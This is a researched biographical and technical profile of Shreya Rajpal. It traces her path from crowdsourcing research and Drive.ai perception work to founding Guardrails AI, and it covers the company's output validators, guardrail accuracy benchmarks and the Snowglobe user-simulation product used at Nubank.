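# Shreya Rajpal: from self-driving cars at Drive.ai to founding Guardrails AI

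## Education and early career: Drive.ai, Apple and Predibase

Shreya Rajpal is a machine-learning engineer who co-founded Guardrails AI, which made software for checking the output of large language models (LLMs). These programs are trained on large amounts of text and write answers to written requests. Rajpal led the company from 2023 until September 2026, when Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, bought it. She now works at Harvey.

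Before that, she attended two universities and worked for three employers. Most of the exact dates come from The Org's career-profile page, *Shreya Rajpal*. Humantic AI's *Shreya Rajpal* gives the same dates for her jobs and degrees, but both pages probably draw on the same public profile, so their agreement is weak evidence. Her student papers are better evidence for the university years. Latent Space's May 2023 podcast *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs* supports the job history, since a host read out the same sequence of employers and she agreed with it.

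### Student research

Rajpal did her bachelor's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi from 2012 to 2016, with a minor in computer science that focused on AI. She says she started in AI in 2014. During a 2015 internship at Deutsche Bank, she analysed the performance of algorithms for high-frequency currency trading and devised a measure for it. She then did a master's in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (2016–2018), where she also worked as a teaching and research assistant. She interned at Pinterest in 2017.

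As a student, Rajpal mainly studied crowdsourcing, in which a requester pays many people online a few cents or less each for short tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is positive or negative. Workers make mistakes, so the requester gives the same question to several of them and combines their answers. In 2015 Rajpal published work on choosing which pool of workers should get a question. *Octopus* (Goel, Rajpal and Mausam, 2017) presents a program that manages a whole batch of questions. According to a footnote, most of the work was done while Karan Goel and Rajpal were students in Delhi.

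The requester wants correct answers, a low bill and quick results, but cannot have all three. Higher pay gets the batch done sooner but uses up more of the budget, so each question gets fewer responses and more errors remain. Earlier programs mostly balanced two of these aims, while Octopus balanced all three by splitting up the job.

Each question has its own "quality manager". This keeps a probability for the two possible answers and for how hard the question is, updates both by Bayes' rule whenever a worker responds, and works out whether another response would be worth its price. In the experiments a wrong answer cost 200 points and a right one cost nothing. If *v* is the program's confidence in the likelier answer, then submitting that answer carries an expected penalty of

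200 × (1 − *v*),

or 20 points at 90 percent confidence. Roughly speaking, another response is worth buying if the program expects it to cut that figure by more than the worker's fee. A "task selector" then hands each arriving worker the question on which one more response should help most.

A "cost setter" can raise or lower the pay rate at fixed intervals. Ideally it would consider the state of every question, but that would make the calculation far too large, so Goel and colleagues summarised the batch in four numbers: the average confidence (rescaled so that a coin-flip counts as 0 and certainty as 1), the expected number of responses still to buy, the time elapsed and the current pay.

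To test how pay affects workers, they had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, label tweets at six rates of pay. At 0.1 cents per tweet, they had about 5,500 of the 8,000 responses they wanted after 24 hours; at 0.6 cents, they had all 8,000 within 12 hours. The higher rate mostly led existing workers to work longer and attracted few new ones. They found no sign that better-paid workers were more accurate.

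On these recorded responses, Octopus scored up to 37 percent better than a method with fixed pay, though a simpler method did slightly better than Octopus when the deadline was short. A smaller live test used 500 tweets, with a single run at each of three deadlines, and compared Octopus with a program that could change the pay but bought only about one response per tweet. Given an hour, Octopus got 74.4 percent right and the other program 71.4, for almost the same money. Given four hours, the scores were 77.4 and 74.4, but Octopus spent $6.23 and the other program 50 cents. The requester sets the penalty for a wrong answer, which determines whether three points of accuracy are worth twelve times the cost. With so few runs, luck may also have affected the results, and Goel and colleagues call the other program unlucky in the one-hour test.

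Guardrails, which Rajpal built six years later, works somewhat similarly. In both cases an ordinary program checks answers from an unreliable source and determines whether to accept one or ask again. The resemblance may not mean much, since she credits Guardrails to her work on self-driving cars and her own trouble with prototypes.

She continued her crowdsourcing research at Illinois. *Holistic Crowd-Powered Sorting via AID* (Rajpal and Parameswaran, 2018), a four-page conference paper, is about using a crowd to sort items when workers vary in accuracy and contradict themselves.

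She also joined a computer-vision project about clothes. Programs that match clothes commonly use an embedding, in which a neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers and the distance between two lists represents how well the items match. With a single measure of distance, if some shoes are close to a hat and the hat is close to a blouse, the shoes end up close to the blouse too, even if they look terrible with it. In *Learning Type-Aware Embeddings for Fashion Compatibility*, Vasileva, Plummer and colleagues (2018) measured distance differently for each pair of clothing types by learning which numbers matter for shoes with hats, which for hats with blouses, and so on. They trained and tested the method on 68,306 outfits from the fashion site Polyvore and on an older, smaller collection, and improved on the best earlier results by 3 to 5 percent. Rajpal was the fourth of six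 authors, so the paper is better evidence of her training in computer vision than of her own ideas.

### Drive.ai

Rajpal's first full-time job called for computer vision. In July 2018 she became a software engineer in perception at Drive.ai, a Californian self-driving start-up that had grown out of Stanford's AI laboratory. The roboticist Carol Reiley co-founded the company and, according to Sequoia Capital's *Meet Carol E* (2020), was formerly its president. The month Rajpal joined, Drive.ai opened a small ride service with bright orange vans in Frisco, Texas. Apple bought the start-up in June 2019, when it was about to close, and took on some of its engineers.

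Engineers usually divide a self-driving system into perception, planning and control. Perception uses sensor data to work out what is around the car, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead moving left at walking pace. Planning uses that description to choose a path and a speed. Control turns the path into movements of the steering, accelerator and brakes. Errors in perception affect the later stages, since the car can't brake for a pedestrian that perception has missed.

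One of the sensors is lidar, which measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing its echo. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, and the object is 30 metres away. Many thousands of pulses in different directions produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. The cloud gives accurate distances but doesn't mark which points belong to a parked van and which to the child beside it. A perception model has to learn that from examples people have labelled.

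Her biographies differ slightly on what she built. Stanford Law School's speaker biography, *Shreya Rajpal*, mentions computer-vision models for perception, while her career profile on The Org describes deep-learning models for lidar "used in production", meaning in the working system and not only in research. The two descriptions are compatible, because many engineers count interpreting lidar data as computer vision. Only the career profile mentions production use.

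Rajpal told Latent Space that Drive.ai used learned components for parts of the driving and more predictable software for the rest, with some form of guarantee where one part met the next, rather than a single neural network from sensor to steering wheel. In another 2023 podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Keeping the AI Revolution on the Rails*, she described the usual arrangement in self-driving as a powerful learned perception model that feeds a decision system based more on rules. She said the hard part was keeping the connection between the two from breaking whenever perception performed badly.

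Perception will sometimes do badly because of what engineers call the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to cause failures. Examples include a mattress in the fast lane and a police officer waving traffic through a red light. These situations make testing hard. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 of them and that a car meets each one once in ten million miles on average. The car will meet one about every thousand miles, but a million miles of test driving, which is a lot for a small company, would still miss about 90 percent of them. More driving helps only slowly, and a clean record is little evidence of how the car would handle the situations that never came up. Training has the same problem, since a model can learn only from examples that somebody has collected.

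### Apple's Special Projects Group

Rajpal moved to Apple in June 2019, the month it bought Drive.ai. The timing suggests that she joined through the acquisition, but this is unconfirmed, and her profiles list the job as an ordinary change of employer. She started as a machine-learning engineer in the Special Projects Group, became a senior engineer in August 2020, and held that post until July 2021.

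Apple is secretive, and there is little public information about her work there. According to The Org, in the senior post she led a large effort to expand the data capabilities of the cross-functional machine-learning team, and developed and deployed machine learning in several unnamed areas. Journalists reported for years that the Special Projects Group was building a car. Apple never announced one, and Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that the company was giving up the project. None of that reporting shows what Rajpal did.

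Rajpal probably worked on autonomous driving at Apple, though these sources don't establish which part of it. In *Trust, but Verify*, a conference talk, Rajpal (2023) said she had spent "a number of years" in self-driving, working across the whole system. Drive.ai accounts for only eleven months, so unless she was using the phrase loosely, some of those years must have been at Apple. *Shreya Rajpal*, a 2026 speaker's page from AI Engineer, places her self-driving work at both companies.

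She has spoken much more freely about her manager, Ian Goodfellow, who invented generative adversarial networks as a doctoral student in 2014. One neural network produces fake images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The method led to the first wave of convincing computer-generated pictures. Goodfellow had just come to Apple from Google Brain, Google's AI research group, and was building the cross-functional machine-learning team when Rajpal joined it.

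Rajpal told Latent Space she was struck by how unusual Goodfellow's suggestions were when he commented on her approach to a technical problem. She also learned from him to ask for help. She was about a year out of university and believed, like most new graduates, that she ought to work a problem out alone before bothering anyone. In her first or second week, the two of them were programming together and ran into trouble with the set-up. By her account, Goodfellow waited exactly 45 seconds before he posted a question on Slack, the office chat. She concluded that it didn't matter whether she solved a problem unaided: "My job is to solve this period." She still calls him a fantastic manager.

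At some point in these years she also worked on making models run more efficiently, though she has not said for which employer. One common technique is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory and answers faster, usually with some loss of accuracy. She believes the best mix of techniques depends on the task, the model's design and the hardware, so engineers have to find it by experiment.

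### Predibase

In August 2021 Rajpal joined Predibase as a founding engineer, the usual title for an early engineering hire at a start-up. Predibase made a platform for training and running machine-learning models. It built the platform on Ludwig, an open-source tool from Uber. Ludwig's users specify a model's inputs and what it should predict in a short configuration file, and the software handles most of the programming.

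She ended up leading Predibase's machine-learning infrastructure, the software that feeds data to a training job, spreads the work over many computers, handles crashes, and serves the finished model to users. InfoQ's *Shreya Rajpal* (2023) lists her as senior engineer and "domain lead" for this area, responsible for making training more stable and effective and for building training and inference (running a trained model) that could scale. The page, dated the end of October 2023, still lists the Predibase job beside her new title at Guardrails AI, but she had already left Predibase by the time of the May podcast, so the text must be older than its date.

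Rajpal told an audience in 2023 that she had spent her whole working life training models, and had found the process so frustrating that she joined a start-up where her job was to make it easier. Even then, a team had to compile a costly dataset, train the model repeatedly under different settings, and set up a service to run it.

Developers who used language models through commercial interfaces avoided most of that labour, but they could no longer fix a bad model in the usual way, by training it on more data. Rajpal ran into this problem at the end of 2022, when she was building small applications on such models, including programs that answered questions about private documents. She told The Cognitive Revolution that the applications worked often enough to be exciting, but not reliably enough to give users what she intended. She could adjust only the wording of the request. She left Predibase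 in March 2023, the same month she released Guardrails.

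## Guardrails: checking a language model's answers before they are used

In early 2023, developers could adjust only the wording of their requests, so they wrote instructions in capitals and added exclamation marks. Rajpal thought this was far from adequate. She knew what a good answer looked like in her own applications, and she wanted to write that down once and have ordinary software enforce it.

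Rajpal used her own credit card agreement as a test case. She wanted a language model to read the contract and return its main terms as JSON, a standard text format for labelled data, so that another program could store them. She told The Cognitive Revolution that she knew a good deal about the right answer in advance. An interest rate has to be a number within a reasonable range, and the name of a fee should be short. A program can check these properties without understanding the contract.

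This led in March 2023 to Guardrails, an open-source Python package that soon became her full-time work. She told Latent Space that if language models turned out to matter less than people hoped, it would probably be because they weren't useful enough in large-scale, everyday operation.

### The company

Rajpal became chief executive of Guardrails AI in May 2023, according to The Org. AI Engineer's *Snowglobe*, a profile of the company's later testing product, names four founders: Rajpal, Diego Oppenheimer, Safeer Mohiuddin and Zayd Simjee. GeekWire mentions only Rajpal and Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer had earlier co-founded the machine-learning start-up Algorithmia, and was also a partner at Factory, a venture firm that invested in Guardrails AI.

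In February 2024, Guardrails AI announced $7.5 million in seed funding. Zetta Venture Partners led the round, and Factory, Pear VC, Bloomberg Beta and GitHub Fund also invested. Zetta's law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, also lists several individual investors, including Ian Goodfellow, Rajpal's former manager at Apple.

On the same day the company opened Guardrails Hub, an online collection of individual checks, which it called validators. The Hub started with 50 validators, some from outside contributors. The press release, TMCnet's *Guardrails AI is Solving the LLM Reliability Problem for AI Developers* (2024), put downloads of the package at more than 10,000 a month. By March 2026 the company was reporting 259,162 downloads in a month. Automated systems often reinstall packages, so neither figure shows how many people used Guardrails.

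### How a guard works

A developer begins by writing a specification for the answer. Rajpal first had developers write it in RAIL (Reliable AI Markup Language), which belongs to the XML family of languages and resembles the code of a web page. Each tag stands for one field, such as the interest rate, and gives the field's description, the validators it has to pass and what to do if it fails one. Rajpal had started with Python classes but found them long-winded. Friends of hers who weren't engineers could pick up RAIL, but many programmers disliked the format, and the question she heard most was "why XML?" By the time of her 2023 conference talk, developers could also write the specification in Python.

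The software builds a guard from the specification. The guard is a wrapper around the call to the language model, and it adds the requirements to the prompt before sending the request. It can wrap any function that takes text and returns text, so developers can change providers and keep their checks.

When the model returns an answer, the guard runs the validators on it. Guardrails AI's *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (2024), Rajpal's post on the opening of the Hub, describes a simple validator that accepts a name only if it is one capital letter followed by lower-case letters. "Sarah" passes and "john" fails. The rule would also reject real names such as "O'Brien", even though the software applies it correctly.

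If every validator passes, the application gets the answer. If one fails, the guard follows the policy that the developer chose for that failure. Suppose the interest rate should be a number and the model returns the text "21.99 percent". The guard can

- re-ask, by sending the model a description of the error and requesting a correction;
- repair the answer by code, here by removing the word and converting the rest to a number;
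- filter out the interest rate and keep the other fields;
- withhold the whole answer; or
- let the answer through and log the failure.

Re-asking takes time and money, so the guard requests only the parts that failed and merges the corrections into the original answer. It also keeps a history of the prompt, the raw answer, the result of each check and any correction, which helps the developer find out what went wrong.

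### A query with the wrong table name

One of Rajpal's favourite examples was text-to-SQL, in which a language model turns a user's plain-English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. When the application starts, the validator sets up a sandbox, an isolated database with the same structure as the real one, and runs every new query there first.

Say a user wants to know how many customers joined in May, and the model writes a query for a table called "customer" when the real name is "customers". The sandbox returns an error. The guard can send that error to the model and ask again, or it can replace the wrong name with the closest match from the list of real ones. Replacing the name is cheaper and faster because it needs no second call to the model. The developer can add other rules, such as rejecting any query that deletes data or reads a private column.

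In the 2023 talk, Rajpal said re-asking with a sandbox had substantially improved the correctness of the queries, though she gave no figures. The sandbox shows only that a query runs. If the model mistakenly counts the customers who joined in March, the query still runs, but the user gets a wrong number. Name matching can also introduce an error if a table of former customers has a similar name.

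### What code can settle

Guardrails can use code to check whether a query runs, whether a field contains a number and whether a summary is under 200 words. It needs a model to judge whether the summary is faithful to its source or whether a reply is rude.

Rajpal advised developers to use the simplest method that works. She preferred to test an answer against an external system, such as the sandbox, or to apply a fixed rule. Failing that, she would use a small model trained for one task, and a second language model only for the hardest questions.

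Her validator for summaries uses embeddings, as the fashion project did, to measure how close each sentence is to the nearest passage in the source. It removes any sentence that scores below a threshold set by the developer. This catches sentences about things the source never mentions, but a sentence that reverses the source's meaning may well score high because it uses nearly the same words.

Rajpal accepted that validators couldn't check every quality of an answer, and she couldn't imagine one that scored humour. She wanted a person to confirm the answer when a mistake would have very serious consequences.

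Fixed rules don't help when a question calls for judgment. In *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based check, unrelated to Rajpal's package, on 29 labelled cases from a system that drafts email replies. Their percentages correspond to the check catching 11 of 16 bad drafts and blocking 4 of 13 good ones. The sample is tiny, but the check was far from reliable.

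### Her case that better models would still need checks

In May 2023 a host of Latent Space asked Rajpal whether the next models would make Guardrails unnecessary. She expected models to become cheaper and faster and to handle longer texts. She also suspected that OpenAI had already added some checks, because the web addresses in its models' answers were valid more often than before. But she thought developers would still need checks, for four reasons.

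One problem was that a model's answers vary. A setting called temperature controls how random its choice of words is, and at zero it should always choose the most likely word. Yet when Rajpal's team ran one experiment five times at temperature zero without changing anything, the scores differed. Providers also update their models without notice, and she had seen prompts stop working as a result. She also thought no amount of training data could cover the long tail of rare cases. Finally, every application has its own rules. For example, a burger chain's chatbot must not recommend a rival. One developer she spoke to found the standard models too cleaned-up for content that was meant to sound authentic.

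Variation between runs is the weakest of these reasons for checking, because a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would need checking just as much. Unannounced model updates are a better reason, since a validator that worked yesterday will at least show that today's answers have changed. For the long tail of rare cases, a check has an advantage over more training. Nobody can foresee every question about a database, but the rule that a query may use only existing tables applies to all of them. The advantage is smaller when the validator is itself a trained model, because it will also handle some rare cases badly.

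The argument from each application's own rules is the strongest, because no provider can know what every business wants. But it assumes that somebody can write the rules down beforehand. Rajpal saw that this is difficult with agents, language models that carry out a task over several steps. An agent sets some of its own goals along the way, so the developer can't specify in advance what a correct result would be for each one. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) raises a related problem, describing packages like hers as checking single inputs and outputs rather than whole sequences of actions.

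### Built-in structured output

In 2023 the most popular use of Guardrails was to get answers in the right structure. Software can now enforce that structure while the model is writing, through a technique called constrained decoding. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step the software blocks every token that would break the required format, or schema, such as a word where the schema requires a number.

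Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested this on five small models and 14 tasks. Without the constraint, the models followed the schema in 79 to 100 percent of tasks, and with it they always did. Some answers also became more accurate, because prices that had been given as text were now given as numbers. But answers that followed the schema could still be wrong. On a task that called for both a web search and an email, the smallest model produced only the search, and another model produced both but wrote only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." in the email.

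Larger models make errors of meaning too. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from documents. On ordinary text, the median model followed the schema 97.5 percent of the time, but the best model got only 83 percent of the individual values right. In one meeting transcript, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned 25 to 35. When they had the provider enforce the schema for three models, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

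The 83 percent makes the models look worse than they are. Singh and colleagues gave no credit for "United States" where the expected answer was "American", and they switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Newer models may do better. Still, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for tool calls, the instructions a model uses to operate other software. Enforcing the schema did not improve accuracy where models already wrote tool calls in a valid format.

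Rajpal was right that checks would still be needed, but built-in tools now do much of what made her package popular. Most of the remaining errors are in an answer's meaning, and catching many of them requires using a model to evaluate the answer.

### How accurate the checks are

Guardrails AI measured this itself. Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) announced a comparison of more than 20 products in six categories. The index plots F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that really are bad) with recall (the share of bad items that the check flags):

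F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, where a perfect check scores 1, the best scores ranged from 0.65 for finding personal data to 0.93 for keeping a chatbot to permitted topics. For detecting hallucinations, which are statements a model has made up, Guardrails AI ranked its own validator first with 0.77. A rival scored 0.75 and was about six times faster, while Google's product scored 0.50.

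In *The LLM Guardrails Index*, a talk on the results, Rajpal (2025) said she was surprised by how badly some popular tools had done. Microsoft's Presidio, which many developers use to mask personal data, scored 0.37 overall and about 0.1 on people's names. The best tool scored only 0.45 on names, whereas scores for email addresses and phone numbers, which follow regular patterns, were mostly above 0.8. Meta's Prompt Guard caught all the requests designed to get around a model's safety rules, known as jailbreaks, but only because it flagged the harmless requests as well.

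The company chose the test data and included its own products in the comparison, so its rankings are somewhat suspect. But it had no obvious motive to make all the products look weak, which makes the low scores more believable. Rajpal sensibly concluded that most guardrails are machine-learning models and that developers should measure them like any other model, whereas in 2023 she had talked more about guarantees.

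Outside tests show similar results. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that five detectors had F1 scores above 0.8 on an easy benchmark and below 0.7 on harder material, and that scores fell further on long documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding a single harmless document to what a guardrail reads can reverse its verdict.

Some answers can't be judged from their text alone. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad (2026) describes checks on advice to refugees, where a judge has to find out whether a charity exists or a law is still in force. Guardrails given only the text often approved claims they couldn't verify. When 35 conference participants compared judges with and without web search, the two gave the same verdict 90 percent of the time, but one of the models hardly ever used the search. In one case, a search exposed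 a factual error that the other judge had missed.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong, and a validator catches 90 percent of the errors but wrongly flags 2 percent of the good answers. It stops 450 errors and lets 50 through. It also stops 190 of the 9,500 good answers, so about 30 percent of its flags are false alarms. The error rate among the answers that reach users falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

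In a real system described in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), about 81 percent of the flagged answers contained hallucinations, but the system did not flag 203 answers that human readers had marked as hallucinatory. Hallucinations were common in that collection, at 35 percent of answers, which makes a flag more likely to be correct.

Developers can add more checks. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that a first layer raised the detection of policy violations from 75 to 83 percent, adding about half a second, and that further layers brought it close to 99 percent. NVIDIA sells such software and ran the test itself. In the invented example, if a second validator of the same quality made its mistakes independently of the first, it would cut the missed errors from 50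 to 5 and raise the number of good answers stopped from 190 to about 376. That independence is hard to achieve. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) notes that a language model acting as judge tends to share the blind spots of the model it is judging. If the second validator misses the same 50 errors as the first, it only stops more good answers.

When the model improves, a larger share of the validator's flags are false. If only 50 of the 10,000 answers were wrong, the original validator would catch 45 of them but also flag 199 good answers, so more than four in five flags would be false. If the guard responds to a flag by asking the model again, a false alarm may require only an extra call. If it withholds every flagged answer, the check is worth having only where a wrong answer does over four times as much harm as losing a good one. This is easily the case for a medical dose, but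 probably not for a restaurant recommendation.

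## What she took from self-driving: guarantees between components, and simulation

A validator checks one answer, but an agent may take many steps before anyone sees a result. When Latent Space asked Rajpal about agents in May 2023, she compared them with Drive.ai's cars and wanted the same kind of guarantees between agents' components. Two years later she drew a second lesson about simulation from self-driving and built a product based on it.

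### Guarantees between components

She planned to break an agent's task into smaller ones and attach a guarantee to the output of each. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If a mistake at any step ruins the result, the agent succeeds about 82 percent of the time. If checks between the steps catch and fix nine mistakes in ten, its success rate rises to about 98 percent.

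This suits a chain of model calls a developer has laid out in advance, because each call can have its own guard. An agent that sets its own goals would also have to generate the criteria for meeting them, and if it misunderstands the task, those criteria may contain the same mistake. Rajpal wanted something more deterministic than models checking each other, but she said it was a hard problem and offered no solution.

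She was also unsure who should be responsible for the checks when an agent uses another company's service. One of the hosts said that Expedia's ChatGPT plug-in included an instruction not to mention other travel websites. Rajpal thought an instruction like that was too weak, since users can get around a model's instructions and the business might not find out for a long time. She would want to check the output as well.

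One partial answer is to put the guarantees on an agent's actions, not its goals. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latin American digital bank Nubank does this. If a question about a missing card requires both the carrier's tracking data and the bank's order record, ordinary code fetches the two together, so the model can't fetch them in the wrong order. The agent may confirm an action only after the tool has reported success. These rules hold whatever the agent is trying to do, but they can't establish that the customer needed a new card.

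Self-driving has moved away from the design Rajpal described. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has also replaced many specialised models with a few large ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls the older arrangement of one model for pedestrians and another for traffic lights impossible to maintain at scale.

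But Waymo still has a separate system in the car check every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The system stops any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer "non-negotiable". In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo explains that the parts of the model are trained together end-to-end and pass each other embeddings, but the model also produces an explicit description of objects and roads, which the checking system can use.

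Waymo now follows only part of this lesson. It no longer wants many small learned parts with a boundary around each, but it does want an independent check before the car moves. Its checking system is partly AI, which makes it less deterministic than what Rajpal had in mind. Waymo also has a commercial interest in arguing for such a check because, as Axios points out, strict safety standards would favour the company with the longest testing record. Newer rivals may yet show that they can do without one.

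Cars and language models also differ in ways that weaken the comparison. Physical limits apply to every car journey, but no equally general rule determines whether a bank should replace a card. A chatbot usually has time to correct itself, because a guard can hold back a bad answer and ask for another. A car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres every second. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that a car has no "refresh" button. An agent loses some of the chatbot's advantage once it can cancel cards or move money.

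### How Snowglobe works

Rajpal introduced Snowglobe in August 2025. In Guardrails AI's *Introducing Snowglobe* (2025), she wrote that most teams tested an agent on 50 to 100 hand-picked examples, which were slow to collect and covered only the cases where everything goes smoothly. Self-driving engineers had faced the same problem of endless possible inputs and had built simulators to deal with it.

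A developer connects the agent to Snowglobe and describes the agent and the tools it can use. Past conversations are optional. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Nubank engineers with Rajpal and her co-founder Zayd Simjee, Snowglobe then identifies what people are likely to want from the agent and generates personas with different aims, manners and personal details. One example from Nubank is Maria Souza, an invented 34-year-old designer who wants her first credit card and writes in curt single lines.

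Maria sends a message, the real agent answers, and her next message depends on that answer. If the agent looks up her address, Snowglobe intercepts the request and returns a made-up address, which has to stay the same for the rest of the conversation. The conversation ends when she gets what she wanted, her goal looks unreachable, or she reaches a limit on turns. The bank's real systems never receive the request, so the test can't reveal faults in them.

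Language models acting as judges then label the conversations. According to AI Engineer, developers can export the results as test sets or training examples, and can rerun a saved set on each new version of the agent. MasterClass used Snowglobe to produce synthetic data, and Changi Airport Group used it to test for made-up statements and toxic replies.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, for example by tricking a bank's agent into revealing another customer's address. Snowglobe mostly simulates people with ordinary requests, such as a customer who gives an old address by mistake or asks two questions at once. An agent that resists every attack could still handle these customers badly.

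Developers could also replay messages from past customers, but those customers were answering the old agent. If the new one asks a different question, the recorded reply may make no sense. Waymo found the same problem with recorded traffic, because the other cars don't react to the test car. This is probably the closest parallel between the two fields.

### The Waymo comparison

Rajpal wrote that Waymo had logged more than 20 million miles on real roads and more than 20 billion in simulation "before being launched". Both figures are real, but Waymo reached them after it launched.

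Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (2018) reports 10 million road miles and nearly 7 billion simulated ones. In April 2020, Waymo (2020) reported 20 million road miles and over 15 billion simulated ones. At its stated rate of about 20 million simulated miles a day, another five billion would have taken around eight months. Engadget's *Waymo's autonomous vehicles have clocked 20 million miles on public roads* includes the two figures that Rajpal used. Autoblog (2020) reported in January 2020 that Waymo was already carrying some members of the public without backup drivers when it passed 20 million road miles.

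The error doesn't affect her main point, since Waymo drove roughly 700 to 1,000 simulated miles for each real one. A more serious problem is that Waymo could use millions of miles of recorded driving to prepare its simulations, while a start-up with a new chatbot may have only a description of what the chatbot is for. Waymo also says that nothing can replace miles driven with no human in control, because they bring up situations that a simulation might oversimplify.

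### What 10,000 conversations can find

Suppose an agent goes wrong in one conversation in 2,000, whenever a customer has moved house since ordering a card. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing the failure at least once in *n* tests is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs in about 1 of every 2,000 conversations, a developer who tests 100 hand-picked examples has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With 10,000 simulated conversations, the chance is about 99 percent, and the developer should expect to see the failure about five times.

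This assumes that simulated customers mention moving house as often as real ones do. If they mention it a tenth as often, the chance falls to about 39 percent. If they never mention it, no number of conversations will reveal the problem.

Somebody also has to notice the failures. A judge that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of good conversations would flag about four of the five failures and 200 good conversations. Real judges can be much worse. Gupta and colleagues' tuned judges agreed with the bank's analysts 73 to 89 percent of the time on the four checks for which the paper gives accuracy figures.

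### Do simulated users behave like people?

The evidence so far suggests that simulated users don't match real people closely enough. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models playing customers made the agent's job easier than people did.

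The transcripts suggest this is because simulated users behaved differently from people. GPT-4o, one of the models playing a customer, wrote short messages in 1 percent of its turns, compared with 29 percent for people, and was polite in 49 percent, compared with about 15 percent for people. Simulated users also tended to give all their details at once and to try a different approach when the agent made a mistake, where a person might complain. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to make it more lifelike, some of its habits improved, but it resembled people less overall.

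The choice of model to play the customer also matters. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only that model, and the agent's success rate moved from 67 to 76 percent. They also compared simulated users with people in four countries. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with about 31 percent of American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39 percent of the time with the Americans. Chance could explain part of these differences, because the researchers graded each task on just five simulated runs, and the agent may have failed all five through bad luck.

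The difference between groups is harder to explain away. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested only in simulation could miss that its agent was serving some customers much worse than others.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the usual simulated user can't decide it no longer wants the product, a serious gap when testing a sales agent. Snowglobe's personas can stop when a goal looks unreachable, but Alcobaça and colleagues don't list losing interest among the possible endings.

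Training may narrow the gap. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that small models trained to act as users resembled real people more closely than leading general-purpose models did. This progress is fairly recent, since four earlier specialised models did badly in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Even a good match on average can mislead, because it can hide changes in what individual users want, as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) notes. To help choose between two agents, simulated users also have to respond to the differences between the agents as real users would.

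### Nubank's results

Rajpal presented the most detailed evidence for Snowglobe in *Simulation-Maxxing* (Rajpal and Gupta, 2026), a conference talk with Aman Gupta, a principal machine-learning engineer at Nubank. She explained the simulator, and he reported what the bank had done with it. Snowglobe supplied simulated conversations, but Nubank built the agents and tested them on its own customers, so the improvements in customer service are Nubank's results.

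The talk's main claim was that Nubank shipped agents 20 times faster, but neither speaker said what that was compared with. Alcobaça and colleagues give a smaller figure that readers can check. Ten versions of an agent for card deliveries took 212 days, or about 21 days each. Five versions of its successor, which handles a wider range of card requests, took 22 days, or 4.4 days each. That is 4.8 times faster, but simulation can't account for the whole gain, because the team had already built one such agent and could reuse its prompts and tools.

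The bank routinely tested proposed changes in simulation and gave them to real customers only if they did better than the current version. For the new card agent, the engineers measured how often it passed a customer to a human unnecessarily. The first version did so in 22.4 percent of simulated conversations. Three revisions were worse, at 28.8 to 34 percent, and a fourth lowered the rate to 16 percent. Simulation may have spared customers three bad versions, but nobody can be sure they were bad without testing them live.

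Nubank then ran a live A/B test that gave some customers the new card agent and others the old delivery agent. The share of sessions resolved without a request for human help was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent. Net promoter score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, was almost 37 points higher. This is a large gain, but because the test compared two different agents, it can't show how much of the gain came from simulation.

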